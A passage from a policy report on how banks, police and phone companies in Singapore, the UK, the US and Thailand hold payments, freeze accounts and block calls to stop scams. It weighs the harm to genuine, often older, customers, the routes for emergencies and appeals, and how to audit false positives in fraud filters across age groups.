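The effect on genuine customers depends partly on how they divide their savings between accounts. A widow with S$60,000 in one account triggers the rule if she moves S$31,000 to a bank that pays more interest. If she keeps S$30,000 in each of two accounts, she can empty one without triggering it. The association advises customers to plan urgent payments, such as share purchases, in advance, which is reasonable for a house purchase but doesn't help in an emergency.

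The rule cannot catch most scams because it applies only to withdrawals of more than S$25,000 in a day, and 78% of reported cases in the first half of 2026 involved less than S$10,000, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). But larger cases account for most of the money lost, and cases of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5% compared with the first half of 2025.

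A one-day pause should work best against scams that rely on panic, such as calls from fake officials, and least against romance scams, whose victims may trust the criminal for years. But losses to panic-based scams fell by 32% and losses to romance scams by 31%, so something else probably explains much of the fall. Investment scam losses fell by only 5%. Singapore introduced several other measures over the same period, including restrictions on people who lend their accounts to criminals. The average loss per older victim rose by 20% to S$42,347, though this could be because the number of small cases fell.

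Singapore's hold costs little to run because it needs no investigation. Britain's hold is slower and needs staff, but it can end within minutes if they confirm that the payment is genuine. A bank with too few staff to ring customers promptly may do less harm with a fixed 24-hour hold than with one that lasts until somebody is free.

### Longer holds for older American investors

US brokerage firms can hold money for much longer, but only for customers aged 65 and over and younger adults whose impairments prevent them from protecting their own interests. Under Rule 2165 of FINRA, the body that oversees these firms, a firm that reasonably believes someone is financially exploiting such a customer can hold a withdrawal or a trade for 15 business days. It can extend the hold if its own review supports the suspicion, and again if it has reported the case to a state authority, up to a total of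 55 business days (about 11 weeks). Many states have similar laws.

The rule gives a 66-year-old less control over her money than a healthy 60-year-old whose payment looks equally suspicious. It allows firms to place holds but does not require them to, so how often a customer's payments are held depends on her firm. The firm must normally notify her and any trusted contact within two business days.

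Because states passed their laws in different years, researchers can compare reports of exploitation before and after each law to see whether the laws protect people. But they can't tell how many genuine withdrawals firms delayed unless firms report how each hold ended, including cases in which the firm concluded that nobody was exploiting the customer.

### Calls from staff and visits from police

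Staff can learn things from a conversation that a score doesn't show. The grandmother can explain that her grandson asked for the money over Sunday lunch, and a trained employee can release the payment within minutes. But criminals tell their victims what to say to bank staff, as Goh Pei Ming, a senior minister of state for home affairs, warned Singapore's parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). A prepared victim may sound more fluent than a genuine customer surprised by the call.

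Even long conversations can fail to protect a customer. Chua (2024), a *Straits Times* reporter, describes a claims manager in her 30s who had more than S$130,000 at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, and wanted to send S$20,000 abroad. Bank staff and police rang her at least five times over three days, for more than 30 minutes each time. She insisted she was lending money to a friend and signed a form accepting responsibility. Within two months she had S$600 left.

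A bank's call about an alert can itself be mistaken for a scam, because the fraud team rings without warning about an urgent problem with the customer's money, just as criminals do. Phone filters may silence the call, and a careful customer may hang up. Singapore's main banks have begun sending a notification through their apps when they ring, so the customer can check that the call is real. Customers who don't use the app need another way to check, such as ringing the number on their bank card.

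Branch staff can also call the police, as they did with the British roofers. Officers can find the criminal outside, which no payment system can do. The harm to a genuine customer is harder to measure, because being questioned by police at a bank counter may embarrass her for years. Staff can reduce it by first talking to her in a private room and explaining why they are worried.

Singapore's police say that they and their partners helped victims avoid losing at least S$127.1 million in the first half of 2026 by contacting them at various stages of a scam. The total covers only victims, so it does not show how many genuine customers had to explain themselves to an officer.

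### Singapore's restriction orders

Since 1 July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to stop a suspected scam victim from transferring money, using cash machines or using credit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). Police must have reason to believe that she will give money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect her. They are supposed to issue a restriction order only when persuasion has failed. The order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, to a maximum of 180 days.

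The order affects every payment, including her electricity bill. She has to ask the police for money to live on and collect it from a branch. The order also covers joint accounts, so a husband who has never spoken to the scammer can lose access to his savings until the police arrange it. The government wanted to exempt regular bills and accounts that need every holder's consent for a payment, but the banks said this would be difficult with their existing systems.

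Ministers expected the police to issue five to ten restriction orders a month, which would have meant about 38 to 75 by mid-February 2026. By 15 February the police had issued 12, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). They had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk, two had run for the full 180 days, and nine were still in force.

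Police seem to be treating the orders as a last resort, given how few there have been. The three that had ended are less encouraging, because only one ended with the police satisfied that the customer was safe. There is no public information on whether the other two customers then sent money to the scammer, or on the number of appeals.

Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. When nearly everyone needs an exception, it makes sense for the order to include one, for example by letting people spend a fixed weekly amount without applying. The ministry decided not to prioritise graduated limits, because the banks would have to make significant changes to their systems. The same limits could also help the many other people whose accounts banks or police freeze, so the changes may be less expensive per person than they look for 12 customers.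 Singapore's Anti-Scam Command froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025, according to *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), though most of these were presumably suspected of receiving stolen money rather than victims' accounts.

Singapore's government introduced a bill to amend the Act in August 2026, and parliament passed it on 9 September (David Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) does not change the test for a restriction order or the order's maximum length. It requires banks to give police the contact details of people who must be told about an order, which should help joint account holders.

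The bill's main new powers target accounts that criminals use. An account disabling order can stop the use of a bank account, phone line or online account for 30 days, and can be extended once by up to 30 more. A service limitation order can restrict a person's access to services for up to three years. Goh told parliament that police would use the longer orders only against mules, people who let criminals use their accounts.

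The account disabling orders could still catch genuine customers. Police need only suspicion to tell a bank to disable every account that meets certain conditions, such as having exchanged money with a particular account. A condition written too broadly could cover a victim who had paid the scammer or an honest person who had sold him a bicycle. Whether this happens will depend on how carefully police write the conditions and whether they test them on past payments first.

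### Overriding a customer who insists

Most customers who insist that a payment is genuine are right. Suppose 95% of genuine customers still want to pay after talking to the bank, compared with half of scam victims. If a payment had a 2% chance of being a scam before the conversation, the customer's insistence lowers that to about 1%. If the chance was 50%, because the police had linked the receiving account to other frauds, insistence lowers it only to about 34%. A bank should therefore usually release a payment when the customer confirms it and the only evidence against it is a modest fraud score. The decision is harder when the evidence is strong and the customer still wants to pay.

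The case for stopping a romance scam victim's payment is that she wants to help a fiancé who does not exist, so the payment would not do what she intends. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), Sun Xueling, then a minister of state for home affairs, described a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man she had met online. He said he worked on an oil rig and would come to Singapore to marry her. Her family and the police tried to convince her he was a scammer, but she believed them only after she had lost the money. A freeze might have kept her savings safe until she learned the truth.

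Supporters also point out that other people share the cost. Families may have to support a victim who has lost everything, and some victims ask the state for help. Under the British refund rule, a customer who insists on paying may be risking the bank's money as well as her own. About 90% of respondents to the Singaporean government's consultation supported the bill, though people whose relatives had been scammed may have been especially likely to respond.

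Opponents of blocking payments argue that adults have the right to decide what to do with their money, even if they decide badly. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. A person may also know the risk and accept it. For example, a retired man who sends £500 to a woman he has never met may think there is an even chance that she is lying, but would rather lose the money than risk abandoning someone in trouble.

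The authorities can be wrong too. In *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, Jamus Lim (2025), an opposition member of parliament, asked how police could be sure of recognising a scam in advance when scammers fool experts. He gave the example of a request to help with someone's hospital bills, which could be a scam, "a cry for help, or something in between". He also suggested that a freeze might only postpone the loss. In *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, Poa (2025) warned that blocking payments to someone a victim loves could drive the victim to despair, and wanted police to consult a social worker before issuing an order. Both nevertheless supported the bill.

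Part of the dispute is about facts. Stopping the payment corrects a mistake if the police can show that the man on the oil rig is using a stolen photograph and has told five other women the same story, but if they only suspect that a real boyfriend is greedy, they are substituting their judgement for hers. Sun made a similar distinction when she told parliament that, where the customer knows the other person in real life, police would issue an order only on "clear and incontrovertible evidence". The same distinction would protect the grandmother, whose grandson is real even if he spends the money foolishly.

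The cost formula alone is not enough to decide when to freeze an account. Suppose a freeze does S$5,000 of harm to a genuine customer and has a one-in-three chance of saving a victim's S$100,000. The formula would then let the police freeze accounts when the chance of a scam was only 13%, so as many as 87 of every 100 people they froze could be making genuine payments. Singapore's test of last resort is far stricter, which suggests that people see being overruled as a harm in itself, beyond the inconvenience.

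A signed form accepting responsibility, like the one OCBC's customer signed, protects the bank more than the customer. It shows that the customer has heard the warning, but if she believes the scammer, she will sign it as readily as she makes the payment.

A time limit is a better compromise. A temporary order gives the police time to find evidence and bring in people the customer trusts, after which she decides for herself. Closing the debate, Sun said that a customer who kept sending money to scammers after the maximum period would be responsible for doing so. The limit answers the objection that the state is taking permanent control of people's money, although 180 days is a long time to have to ask the police for money to buy groceries.

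Poa and Lim each proposed letting people opt out. Under Poa's version, a customer would apply in person, have counselling and wait 30 days before the opt-out took effect. The wait would make it harder for a criminal to coach a victim through the process, but a romance scammer who had already spent two years on a victim could wait out the 30 days. Lim suggested letting people choose before any scammer had reached them. The government adopted neither proposal, and Sun replied that the orders were already temporary and a last resort.

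A customer could also choose stricter holds on her own payments in advance and instruct her bank to keep to them even if she later insists that a payment is genuine.

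## Routes for emergencies, carers and known contacts, and appeals against wrong blocks

Any hold or block will sometimes stop an urgent payment. If the grandson who dropped his phone in a canal has to pay his letting agent by five o'clock, his grandmother needs a way to send the £600 in time. But a criminal can tell a victim to use the same route. If the bank releases money for hospital bills, the criminal will invent one. Goh told Singapore's parliament that appeals carry the same risk, because scammers are likely to coach mules on how to get their accounts back.

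Whether an exemption does more good than harm depends on how often genuine customers and scam victims each use it. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £5,000, of which 100 are scams, and a hold is worth keeping only if the chance of a scam is above 2%. If 540 of the 900 genuine customers and 10 of the 100 victims get through an emergency route, 1.8% of the released payments are scams, so the bank is right to release them. If criminals learn the route and coach 30 victims through it, the share rises to 5.3%, and the bank should ask for better proof. On these figures, genuine customers have to be more than five times as likely as victims to get through. The bank can check the share for each route by counting the scams that customers later report among the payments it released.

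A route passes this test more easily when it relies on something the criminal can't supply, such as an arrangement the customer made before she met him or a fact staff can confirm with someone else. The times in the table are estimates because banks and phone companies differ.

| Route | Who sets it up | Time needed | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known payees or callers | The customer, or a relative who manages her call blocker | Minutes, plus any waiting period | A victim adds the criminal; a criminal displays a listed number |
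| Verified caller identity | The hospital or bank, with phone companies | Weeks, but only once | The phone can't show it; a scammer registers a similar name |
| Trusted contact | The customer | Minutes, in advance | The contact is unreachable, deceived or the abuser |
| Carer with permission to use the account | The customer and carer, through the bank | Days | Permission ends if the customer loses mental capacity |
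| Power of attorney | The customer, while she has mental capacity | Weeks or months | The attorney steals or is deceived |
| Calling back on a known number | Nobody | Minutes | The relative's phone is lost; the criminal supplied the number |
| Urgent check by staff | The bank | Minutes to a day | Long queues, closed branches, coached victims |

### Known payees and Singapore's exemptions

Singapore's 24-hour hold on payments that would drain a large account shows how hard it is to choose exemptions. The banks exempt recurring payments and bills paid to organisations they recognise as billers. A criminal would find it hard to become a recognised biller, but could more easily persuade a victim to set up a new recurring payment. A bank would therefore be safer exempting only recurring payments that have already gone out several times.

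Customers can't approve other payees in advance. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) gives the customer's own safety as the reason. A woman who knows on Monday that she will pay her solicitor on Friday therefore can't clear the payment early, even though the banks advise planning ahead. A scammer could also get himself approved in advance, but the bank could wait a week before the approval takes effect, check the receiving account for fraud reports during that week, and limit the approval to one sum. Like any delay, this would not stop a romance scammer who is willing to wait.

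The most common request seems to be an exemption for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Tan Peng Boon asked for this in his letter to the *Straits Times*. Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked for it too, along with an exemption for payments to government agencies. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS's chairman replied that bills from agencies that banks recognise as billers were already exempt.

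In their reply to the letters, the Association of Banks in Singapore and MAS gave two reasons why the banks refused the own-account exemption. A bank can't tell who owns an account at another bank, and banks have seen scams in which money moves between the victim's own accounts before it disappears. Better technology could help identify the owner, and Britain's confirmation of payee already compares names, although two people can share one. But even a perfect ownership check wouldn't stop these scams, because a criminal can tell a victim to move her savings to whichever of her banks has the weakest controls. That bank is then the only one that can stop the money. A long history of payments would be better evidence than a matching name, so a bank could exempt an account that has received the customer's money every month for two years.

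The rule also excludes smaller accounts, partly because the association thought a lower minimum could cause too many false alerts. It doesn't cover cash withdrawals from branches and cash machines either, so genuine customers can get cash immediately in an emergency. Criminals can exploit this by sending a courier to collect the cash, as the voice-clone scammer did with Sharon Brightwell in Florida.

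A customer with an urgent payment can ask the bank to verify it during the 24 hours. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, she can do this at a branch, at a cash machine or by ringing the contact centre, depending on what her bank offers. A cash machine can confirm her card and PIN, but this doesn't reveal an authorised scam, because the customer makes the payment herself. Staff at a counter can also ask what the payment is for and notice whether someone is giving her instructions by phone. If she is housebound and her bank doesn't offer verification through the contact centre, she has no urgent route.

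Lists of known callers are easier to set up, since a phone can let through anyone in its owner's contacts. Families often don't know which number a hospital will call from, so a patient can ask at an appointment and save the number. This doesn't help with calls from withheld numbers.

### Verified names for hospitals and banks

Hospitals could spare patients this work by sending a verified name with each call, so that the screen showed the hospital instead of an unknown number. Each hospital would have to register its numbers, and phone companies would have to display the name. In its *Eighth Report and Order* (2025), the FCC required phone companies to block numbers that should never make calls, but decided not to require them, for now, to display verified names.

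Someone with an old landline phone that has no screen would also not see a verified name. Criminals would try to register names that sound official, such as "Hospital Appointments", so the company that approves names would have to check who is applying. A small surgery might never register, and patients who had learned to expect a name might then ignore its calls.

US federal call-blocking regulations (eCFR) prohibit phone companies from blocking calls to the emergency number 911. Companies must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers. The regulations do not mention ordinary calls from hospitals, so a clinic ringing about a test result has no such protection.

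Banks can use their own apps to confirm that a call is really from them, but Singapore's banks send these notifications only to customers who use a digital token, the banking app feature that approves payments. Many people who bank by phone or at a branch therefore don't receive them.

### Trusted contacts, carers and attorneys

FINRA requires US brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual customer. Naming one takes minutes and gives that person no power over the account. If the grandmother has named her daughter, the bank can quickly check with her whether a grandson really is buying a flat.

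This works badly when the request is genuine and private. The grandson may have asked his grandmother not to tell his mother that he is about to lose his flat. If the bank rings his mother, it breaks his confidence to check a genuine payment. Staff can avoid this by asking the grandmother whom to ring this time, although a victim coached by a scammer may name an accomplice.

The trusted contact may be the abuser. Suppose a customer's son is her contact and is pressing her to pay him. If the bank calls him, he learns that it is suspicious and can vouch for the payment. Whenever she spends money he hopes to inherit, he could also tell the bank that she is confused. FINRA's rule on holds lets a firm not notify a trusted contact whom it reasonably believes to be exploiting the customer, but this helps only if the firm already suspects him.

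Some safeguards work without that suspicion. The bank's system can refuse to use a contact who is receiving the payment or has recently received others, and staff can ask customers to name two people from different households. A contact should be able to give information but not to approve or veto a payment. Banks should be especially careful with contacts added in the past few weeks, because a romance scammer may have persuaded the customer to name him. The customer also needs to be able to change her contacts without her son finding out, for instance by speaking to staff alone if he can open her banking app.

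Many British banks let a customer authorise another person, such as a carer who pays her bills, to use her account, but this permission ends if she loses the mental capacity to give it. Some families skip the paperwork and share a card or password. If a daughter then logs in as her 84-year-old mother from a new phone in another town, the bank's filter may block the account because the login looks like a thief's. A separate login for the carer, with its own spending limit, removes this kind of false alarm and lets the customer see who paid for what.

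A power of attorney is a legal document that lets someone else make decisions on a person's behalf. In England and Wales, a customer can make a lasting power of attorney for her finances only while she has mental capacity. Registering it takes weeks or months, and each of her banks then has to record it. If she loses capacity without one, her family may have to ask the Court of Protection to appoint a deputy, which can take even longer. Neither arrangement can be set up in time for a payment due the same day, such as one to a letting agent.

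An attorney with a valid power of attorney can still steal or fall for a scam, so the bank should keep checking the payments attorneys make, particularly payments to themselves. An honest attorney can greatly reduce the harm of a false alarm. If the bank suspects that a criminal is deceiving a housebound customer, it can restrict her login but leave her attorney's login active, so that he can still pay for her food.

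### Calling back and checking with staff

The simplest check needs no setup. The grandmother hangs up and rings her grandson on the number she has used for years. If he knows nothing about the request, she has uncovered the scam without involving the bank. If he confirms it, she has much better evidence that the request is genuine than any filter can offer.

If her grandson's phone really is in the canal, calling him back will not work. She can ring the letting agent on a number she has found herself, or reply to the text and ask for her grandson to call from the friend's phone. The voice may be cloned, so she should ask him something a stranger could not find out online. Some families agree on a code word beforehand. This is quick to arrange, but people forget the word, and a frightened person may give it away by saying it herself when she asks "is it really you?"

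Customers can check a call that seems to come from their bank by ringing the number on their card or, at most large British banks, 159, a short number created for this purpose. Staying on the same call is risky, since criminals often offer to transfer the victim to someone in authority. Singapore's banks tell customers that they never transfer calls to police or government officers, so customers can recognise such an offer as a scam.

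Urgent checks by staff are the last resort when nothing has been set up in advance. They work best when staff confirm a fact outside the conversation, for example by ringing a solicitor on the number listed in the professional register. They work badly when the customer has to wait for a call that her phone may silence. The bank can instead give her a reference number that lets her skip the queue when she rings in, which also protects her from criminals who ring pretending to be the bank.

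### Thailand's frozen accounts

In September 2025, Thailand was freezing accounts faster than it could release them. It targeted accounts suspected of receiving scam money rather than victims' accounts. After a victim reported a scam, the authorities traced the money and froze every account it had passed through, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of Thailand's central bank, said victims took about 20 hours on average to report a scam. By then, criminals had spent some of the money, so it had reached the people they bought things from.

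A food stall that took a transfer from a criminal could end up on the money trail. Thai PBS World describes complaints from many small retailers that banks had frozen their accounts with little or no warning, leaving them unable to use their own money. In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure*, a ministry official insisted that the authorities suspended only the suspect amount and that the accounts stayed open. Both may be true of different cases, since police could also order a full freeze. But for an owner whose whole balance came from that day's sales, a partial suspension might have much the same effect as a full freeze.

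Thai authorities flagged an average of 10,000 accounts a week that month, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025). On 15 September the central bank and the Thai Bankers' Association promised to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours, or one working day at most. Releasing an account had previously taken three to seven days, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). The new process used a telephone hotline, and reviewers met three times a day.

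Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 were false alarms. Of just over 100 cases reviewed on 14 September, officials released 11. The Nation reports that most of the others had a direct link to the money trail, whereas Pattaya Mail quotes Daranee blaming "verification limitations". These explanations have different implications. A direct link is weak evidence of guilt, because an honest food seller can have one after serving a criminal. A better test is whether the account's transactions look normal for its owner, which Kaohoon International lists among the reviewers' checks.

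More than 1,300 people asked the hotline to unblock an account, but only 300 gave the required name, identity card number, account number and bank name. Officials released about 10% of those 300 accounts. Some of the other 1,000 people may have been mules who didn't want to give their details. But asking again for a missing account number takes one phone call, and without that call an honest shopkeeper's account would have stayed frozen.

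Fear of freezes also spread to people whose accounts had not been frozen. A pork satay seller in Nakhon Ratchasima put up a notice refusing transfers. The central bank attributed unusually high cash withdrawals in September 2025 to worry about freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Many shops also took more cash, and habits returned to normal by October. A cost calculation that counts only the customers a bank has blocked would miss this harm. Cash also has risks for older people, who may keep it at home, where fraud filters can't protect it.

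Thailand has continued the crackdown, closing more than 351,000 accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, or about 9,000 a week, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Under draft criteria that Thairath described in 2026, banks would suspend all of an identified mule's accounts at every bank, and would freeze some high-risk accounts before any victim had complained. Someone wrongly identified as a mule would have no usable account at any bank.

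### Appeals and living money in Singapore

Singapore's new account disabling orders raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Goh promised that police would tell account holders about an order as soon as practicable and offer an appeal, but left the timetable for later. Account holders can apply for a reasonable amount for daily expenses, which police will consider separately from the appeal. This is sensible because a person may need money for food long before anyone can establish whether he is a money mule.

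The longer restrictions on known mules leave customers with more access to their accounts. They apply to online banking and cash machines, but customers can still receive their salaries and use branch counters, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). Counter service doesn't help someone who can't travel to a branch. Major banks also offered nearly 8,300 limited accounts in 2025 to people whose ordinary accounts they had closed. From October 2026, local banks were due to offer a basic account to almost every citizen or permanent resident in that position.

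An older police power has fewer safeguards. Fadli Fawzi pointed out that police can freeze an account under the Criminal Procedure Code with no maximum period, no duty to give reasons and no appeal. The owner has to apply to a court for money for food, rent or medicine. He proposed releasing modest sums automatically, which would help most of the people least able to apply.

Wrong flags can also spread from one account to others. Under the new law, police can share a suspect account with other companies, which then look for linked accounts. In a trial with banks, each account that police shared led on average to the discovery of one more. If the first suspicion is mistaken, an appeal that clears only the first account leaves the others frozen. Goh accepted that institutions need to correct errors quickly, but the details are still to come.

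### How blocked callers can appeal in the US

Callers can't appeal against a block they don't know about. According to MS Law Group's *FCC call blocking grace period is ending*, US phone companies that block calls based on statistical analysis must return a code to the caller's network, and since 25 March 2026 that code has had to display as "Network Blocked". The older code usually displayed as "Decline", which a hospital clerk could mistake for a patient rejecting the call.

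Under the federal regulations, the patient's phone company must publish a contact point for complaints about mistaken blocking. It must handle these complaints without charging the caller, and if it agrees that a block was wrong, it must promptly stop blocking the number. For disputes over caller-ID authentication, it must also give an update within 24 hours. The patient can request a list of calls blocked in the previous 28 days, which must reach her within three business days. She could use the list to see whether the hospital had tried to ring, but it doesn't include calls that her own phone silenced or screened.

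Labels have weaker protection. USTelecom's *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026), voluntary guidance from the phone industry's trade body, extends appeals to warnings such as "Scam Likely". Companies that follow it commit to deciding at least 95% of qualifying requests on time, which means within two business days for ordinary requests and one for critical requests, including those about urgent notices from medical providers. They should not require a fee or an account. But the "Network Blocked" code does not report labels, so a clinic may learn that its calls are labelled only when a patient mentions it.

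One business day is also too slow for a hospital trying to fill a cancelled appointment that afternoon, and a clinic that complains on Friday evening may wait until Monday or later. The process is designed for organisations, which have to identify the affected numbers and explain why the treatment is wrong, and a grandson calling from a borrowed phone will not do that. In a 2026 notice on a proposed robocall scorecard, the FCC said that phone companies handle disputed blocks differently and asked for the best sources of data on mistakes.

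### What a usable appeal needs

A formal complaint to a bank can take weeks, and the ombudsman awards that sometimes follow come long after the deadline has passed. An appeal meant to release a payment or restore an account needs at least the following:

- **A notice with a reason.** It should state what the bank or phone company has stopped, the exact amount, when the restriction ends and how to challenge it. "Another customer has reported this account" is specific enough to answer without revealing how the filter works.
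- **A person with authority to decide.** The customer should be able to speak to someone who can release the money, and a different member of staff should review a refusal.
- **A time limit that matches the harm.** A payment with a deadline today needs an answer in hours, including at weekends. If staff miss the limit and the only evidence is a modest risk score, the bank should release the payment.
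- **A channel that works without the blocked account.** A customer who has lost her app needs a free phone number or a branch, and one who is deaf or housebound needs text relay or a home visit. She should be able to have a helper on the call, with a chance to speak to staff alone in case the helper is the abuser.
- **Money to live on.** The bank should leave a fixed weekly amount available for food, medicine and bills while it considers the appeal, without a separate application.
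- **Help with incomplete requests.** Staff should ask for a missing detail before they reject an appeal.
- **Evidence from outside the conversation.** A fluent explanation should count for less than a call to the solicitor or landlord on a number that staff have found themselves.
- **A correction that reaches everyone.** The bank should withdraw its warning from every company that received it, and record the outcome so that the same payment does not raise the same alarm next month.

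## Auditing false positives across age and vulnerability

An audit shows which customers the filter wrongly flags most often, including those whose cases are never corrected because they don't notice the mistake or don't appeal. Someone who did not build the filter should run the audit at least once a year and after any large change to the model.

### Recording every check

The bank needs a record of every payment that the filter scores, including those it lets through. A file of alerts alone can show how many were false, but not how often a genuine payment triggers one. For each payment, the bank should store:

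- the score, the threshold in force at the time, and the type and size of the payment
- the bank's response, and when it began and ended
- whether the customer paid, gave up or appealed, and how any appeal ended
- the outcome, the date the bank learned it, and the evidence for it, such as a victim's report or a check by staff, with "unknown" as a permitted answer
- the customer's age band and any vulnerability flag, as they stood at the moment of payment

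Broad age bands hide problems. "Over 50" groups a working 52-year-old with a 90-year-old in a care home. A large bank could use under 40, 40–64, 65–74, 75–84, and 85 and over, while a small one may have to merge some of these.

How long genuine payments are held matters as much as how many are held. Suppose a bank holds 0.5% of genuine payments in every age band, but typically releases them after 40 minutes for customers under 65 and after 26 hours for those over 85, many of whom don't use the app. The false-positive rates are equal, but a grandson waiting for money from the older customer could lose his flat. Auditors should compare each group's typical release time and the time for the slowest tenth of its releases.

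Auditors should wait the same length of time for each group's outcomes to emerge. Six months, the period Frontier Economics used for scam losses, is a reasonable choice. With a shorter period, a group whose scams are discovered late would appear to have more false alarms than it really does.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

A bank that records every stopped payment as a scam also trains its next model on false labels. Suppose a filter stops 100 payments from customers over 75, and two are scams. If the bank records all 100 as scams, the next model will learn that such payments are dangerous and stop more of them, while the bank's recorded precision stays at 100%. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), which simulated this cycle in fraud detection, stresses that a system cannot reliably be made fair while the problem remains. The bank should find out which stopped payments were scams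 before it compares groups.

Staff can do much of this by phoning a sample of customers who abandoned payments, but they may reach some groups less often. Suppose they call 200 customers under 65 and 200 over 75. They reach 180 of the younger customers, and 126 confirm that the payment was genuine. They reach 120 of the older customers, and 84 confirm it. In both groups, that is 70% of the customers reached. But depending on how many of the unreached customers' payments were genuine, the true share could be from 63% to 73% for the younger group and from 42% to 82% for the older one. Before drawing a conclusion, staff should try to contact the older customers they missed by letter or at their branch.

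Staff also have to choose which cases to check. Insurers usually investigate only the claims with the highest fraud scores. In simulations reported in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), a model that learned only from those claims could settle on wrong estimates. Choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for higher scores, appeared to correct this. A bank can choose payments to follow up in the same way, as long as it records each payment's chance of selection. If staff check one in 100 low-scored alerts, each alert they check counts as 100 in the totals.

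The auditors can draw a random sample of blocked calls from the records of customers who agree to take part, trace the numbers and ask the customers whether they would have wanted the calls. Participants should give their own age and circumstances, because the phone company may not know who uses a line, for example when a daughter pays for her mother's phone. The company's records won't include calls that the phone itself silenced or screened, so the auditors need to collect those from the handset.

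Even a complete set of past outcomes can't prove that a filter is accurate today, as Deng (2026) shows in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* Until today's outcomes arrive, the bank's records would be the same whether every automatic decision today was right or every one was wrong, so to judge the filter's current accuracy, the bank has to assume something about how fast error rates can change.

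Deng's method makes that assumption explicit by setting a stricter test for older evidence. Suppose a bank accepts an error rate of up to 1% and assumes the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. If its evidence is four months old, the bank must show an error rate below 0.6%, after allowing for chance. The bank sets separate limits for wrong approvals and wrong blocks, and staff decide any case for which the evidence falls short.

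Deng tested this on three public datasets with simulated audits. On one, the method automated 84.4% of decisions, but people still reviewed 24.1% of cases because they also audited a share of the automatic ones. Auditing too few cases meant it took longer to gather enough evidence to justify automation, and auditing too many used up the staff time that automation was meant to save. If a bank applied the same test to each age group, staff would probably have to keep making decisions about the smallest groups the longest.

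### When a bank may randomise

Randomly choosing which customers to phone is easy to justify because nobody loses protection. Randomly releasing payments that the bank would normally hold is harder to justify, but it provides evidence the bank can't get by phone. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), online shops often approve a fixed share of transactions as a control group, whatever their fraud scores. This gives the shops an unbiased sample but deliberately lets some fraud through.

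The experiment costs least near the threshold. In the earlier example, where a £5,000 payment has a 2% chance of being a scam and a hold stops half of scams, releasing 1,000 payments with only a warning would let through ten scams that a hold would have stopped. Those scams would cost £50,000, but releasing the payments would spare genuine customers £49,000 of harm. The bank would cover the scam losses through refunds, so its customers as a group would benefit.

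But a refund does not remove a victim's distress, so the bank should randomise only under strict conditions. It should choose only between mild responses, such as a warning and a hold of a few hours, and only for payments where it doesn't know which is better. It should exclude large payments and any payment with specific evidence of fraud, such as a fraud report about the receiving account. It should also refund every victim in full, including for losses that the British refund rule excludes. Randomly freezing accounts, or releasing payments that are as likely as not to be scams, would be wrong however useful the data.

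An ethics panel or another body outside the fraud team should approve the trial and have the power to end it. In this example, the bank expects about 20 scams among the 1,000 payments. If that estimate is right, 30 or more would occur only about 2% of the time, so the panel could set the trial to stop at 30.

If a bank asked for consent to a test release at the moment of payment, a criminal coaching the victim would learn how to get the money released. The bank can instead tell all customers in advance that it runs such tests, and let them opt out. It should exclude anyone it knows cannot make that choice, but excluding every vulnerable customer would leave it with no data on the people a false alarm may harm most. The day after a release, staff can ring any vulnerable customer who was included.

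### Why two fair measures can conflict

Once a bank has the outcomes, it can compare groups in several ways. It can check whether genuine customers of every age run the same risk of a false alarm (equal false-positive rates), or whether an alert is equally likely to be right whoever sets it off (equal precision). If one group receives more scams than another, a filter generally can't meet both standards while catching the same share of scams in each group.

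Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the reason in a study of COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that its precision was equal for both groups. Both were right. The reoffending rate in the data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, and this equation links the measures:

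false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of scams caught

If a fraud filter has the same precision and catches the same share of scams in two groups, but the base rate of scams differs between them, its false-positive rates must differ too. The only exception is a filter that makes no false alarms.

Suppose 200 in every million payments by older customers are scams, compared with 100 in every million by younger customers. Each of the three filters in the table equalises two of the measures.

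| Equal in both groups | Group | False-positive rate | Scams caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate and scams caught | Older | 0.50% | 80% | 3.1% |
| | Younger | 0.50% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Precision and scams caught | Older | 0.50% | 80% | 3.1% |
| | Younger | 0.25% | 80% | 3.1% |
| False-positive rate and precision | Older | 0.50% | 40% | 1.6% |
| | Younger | 0.50% | 80% | 1.6% |

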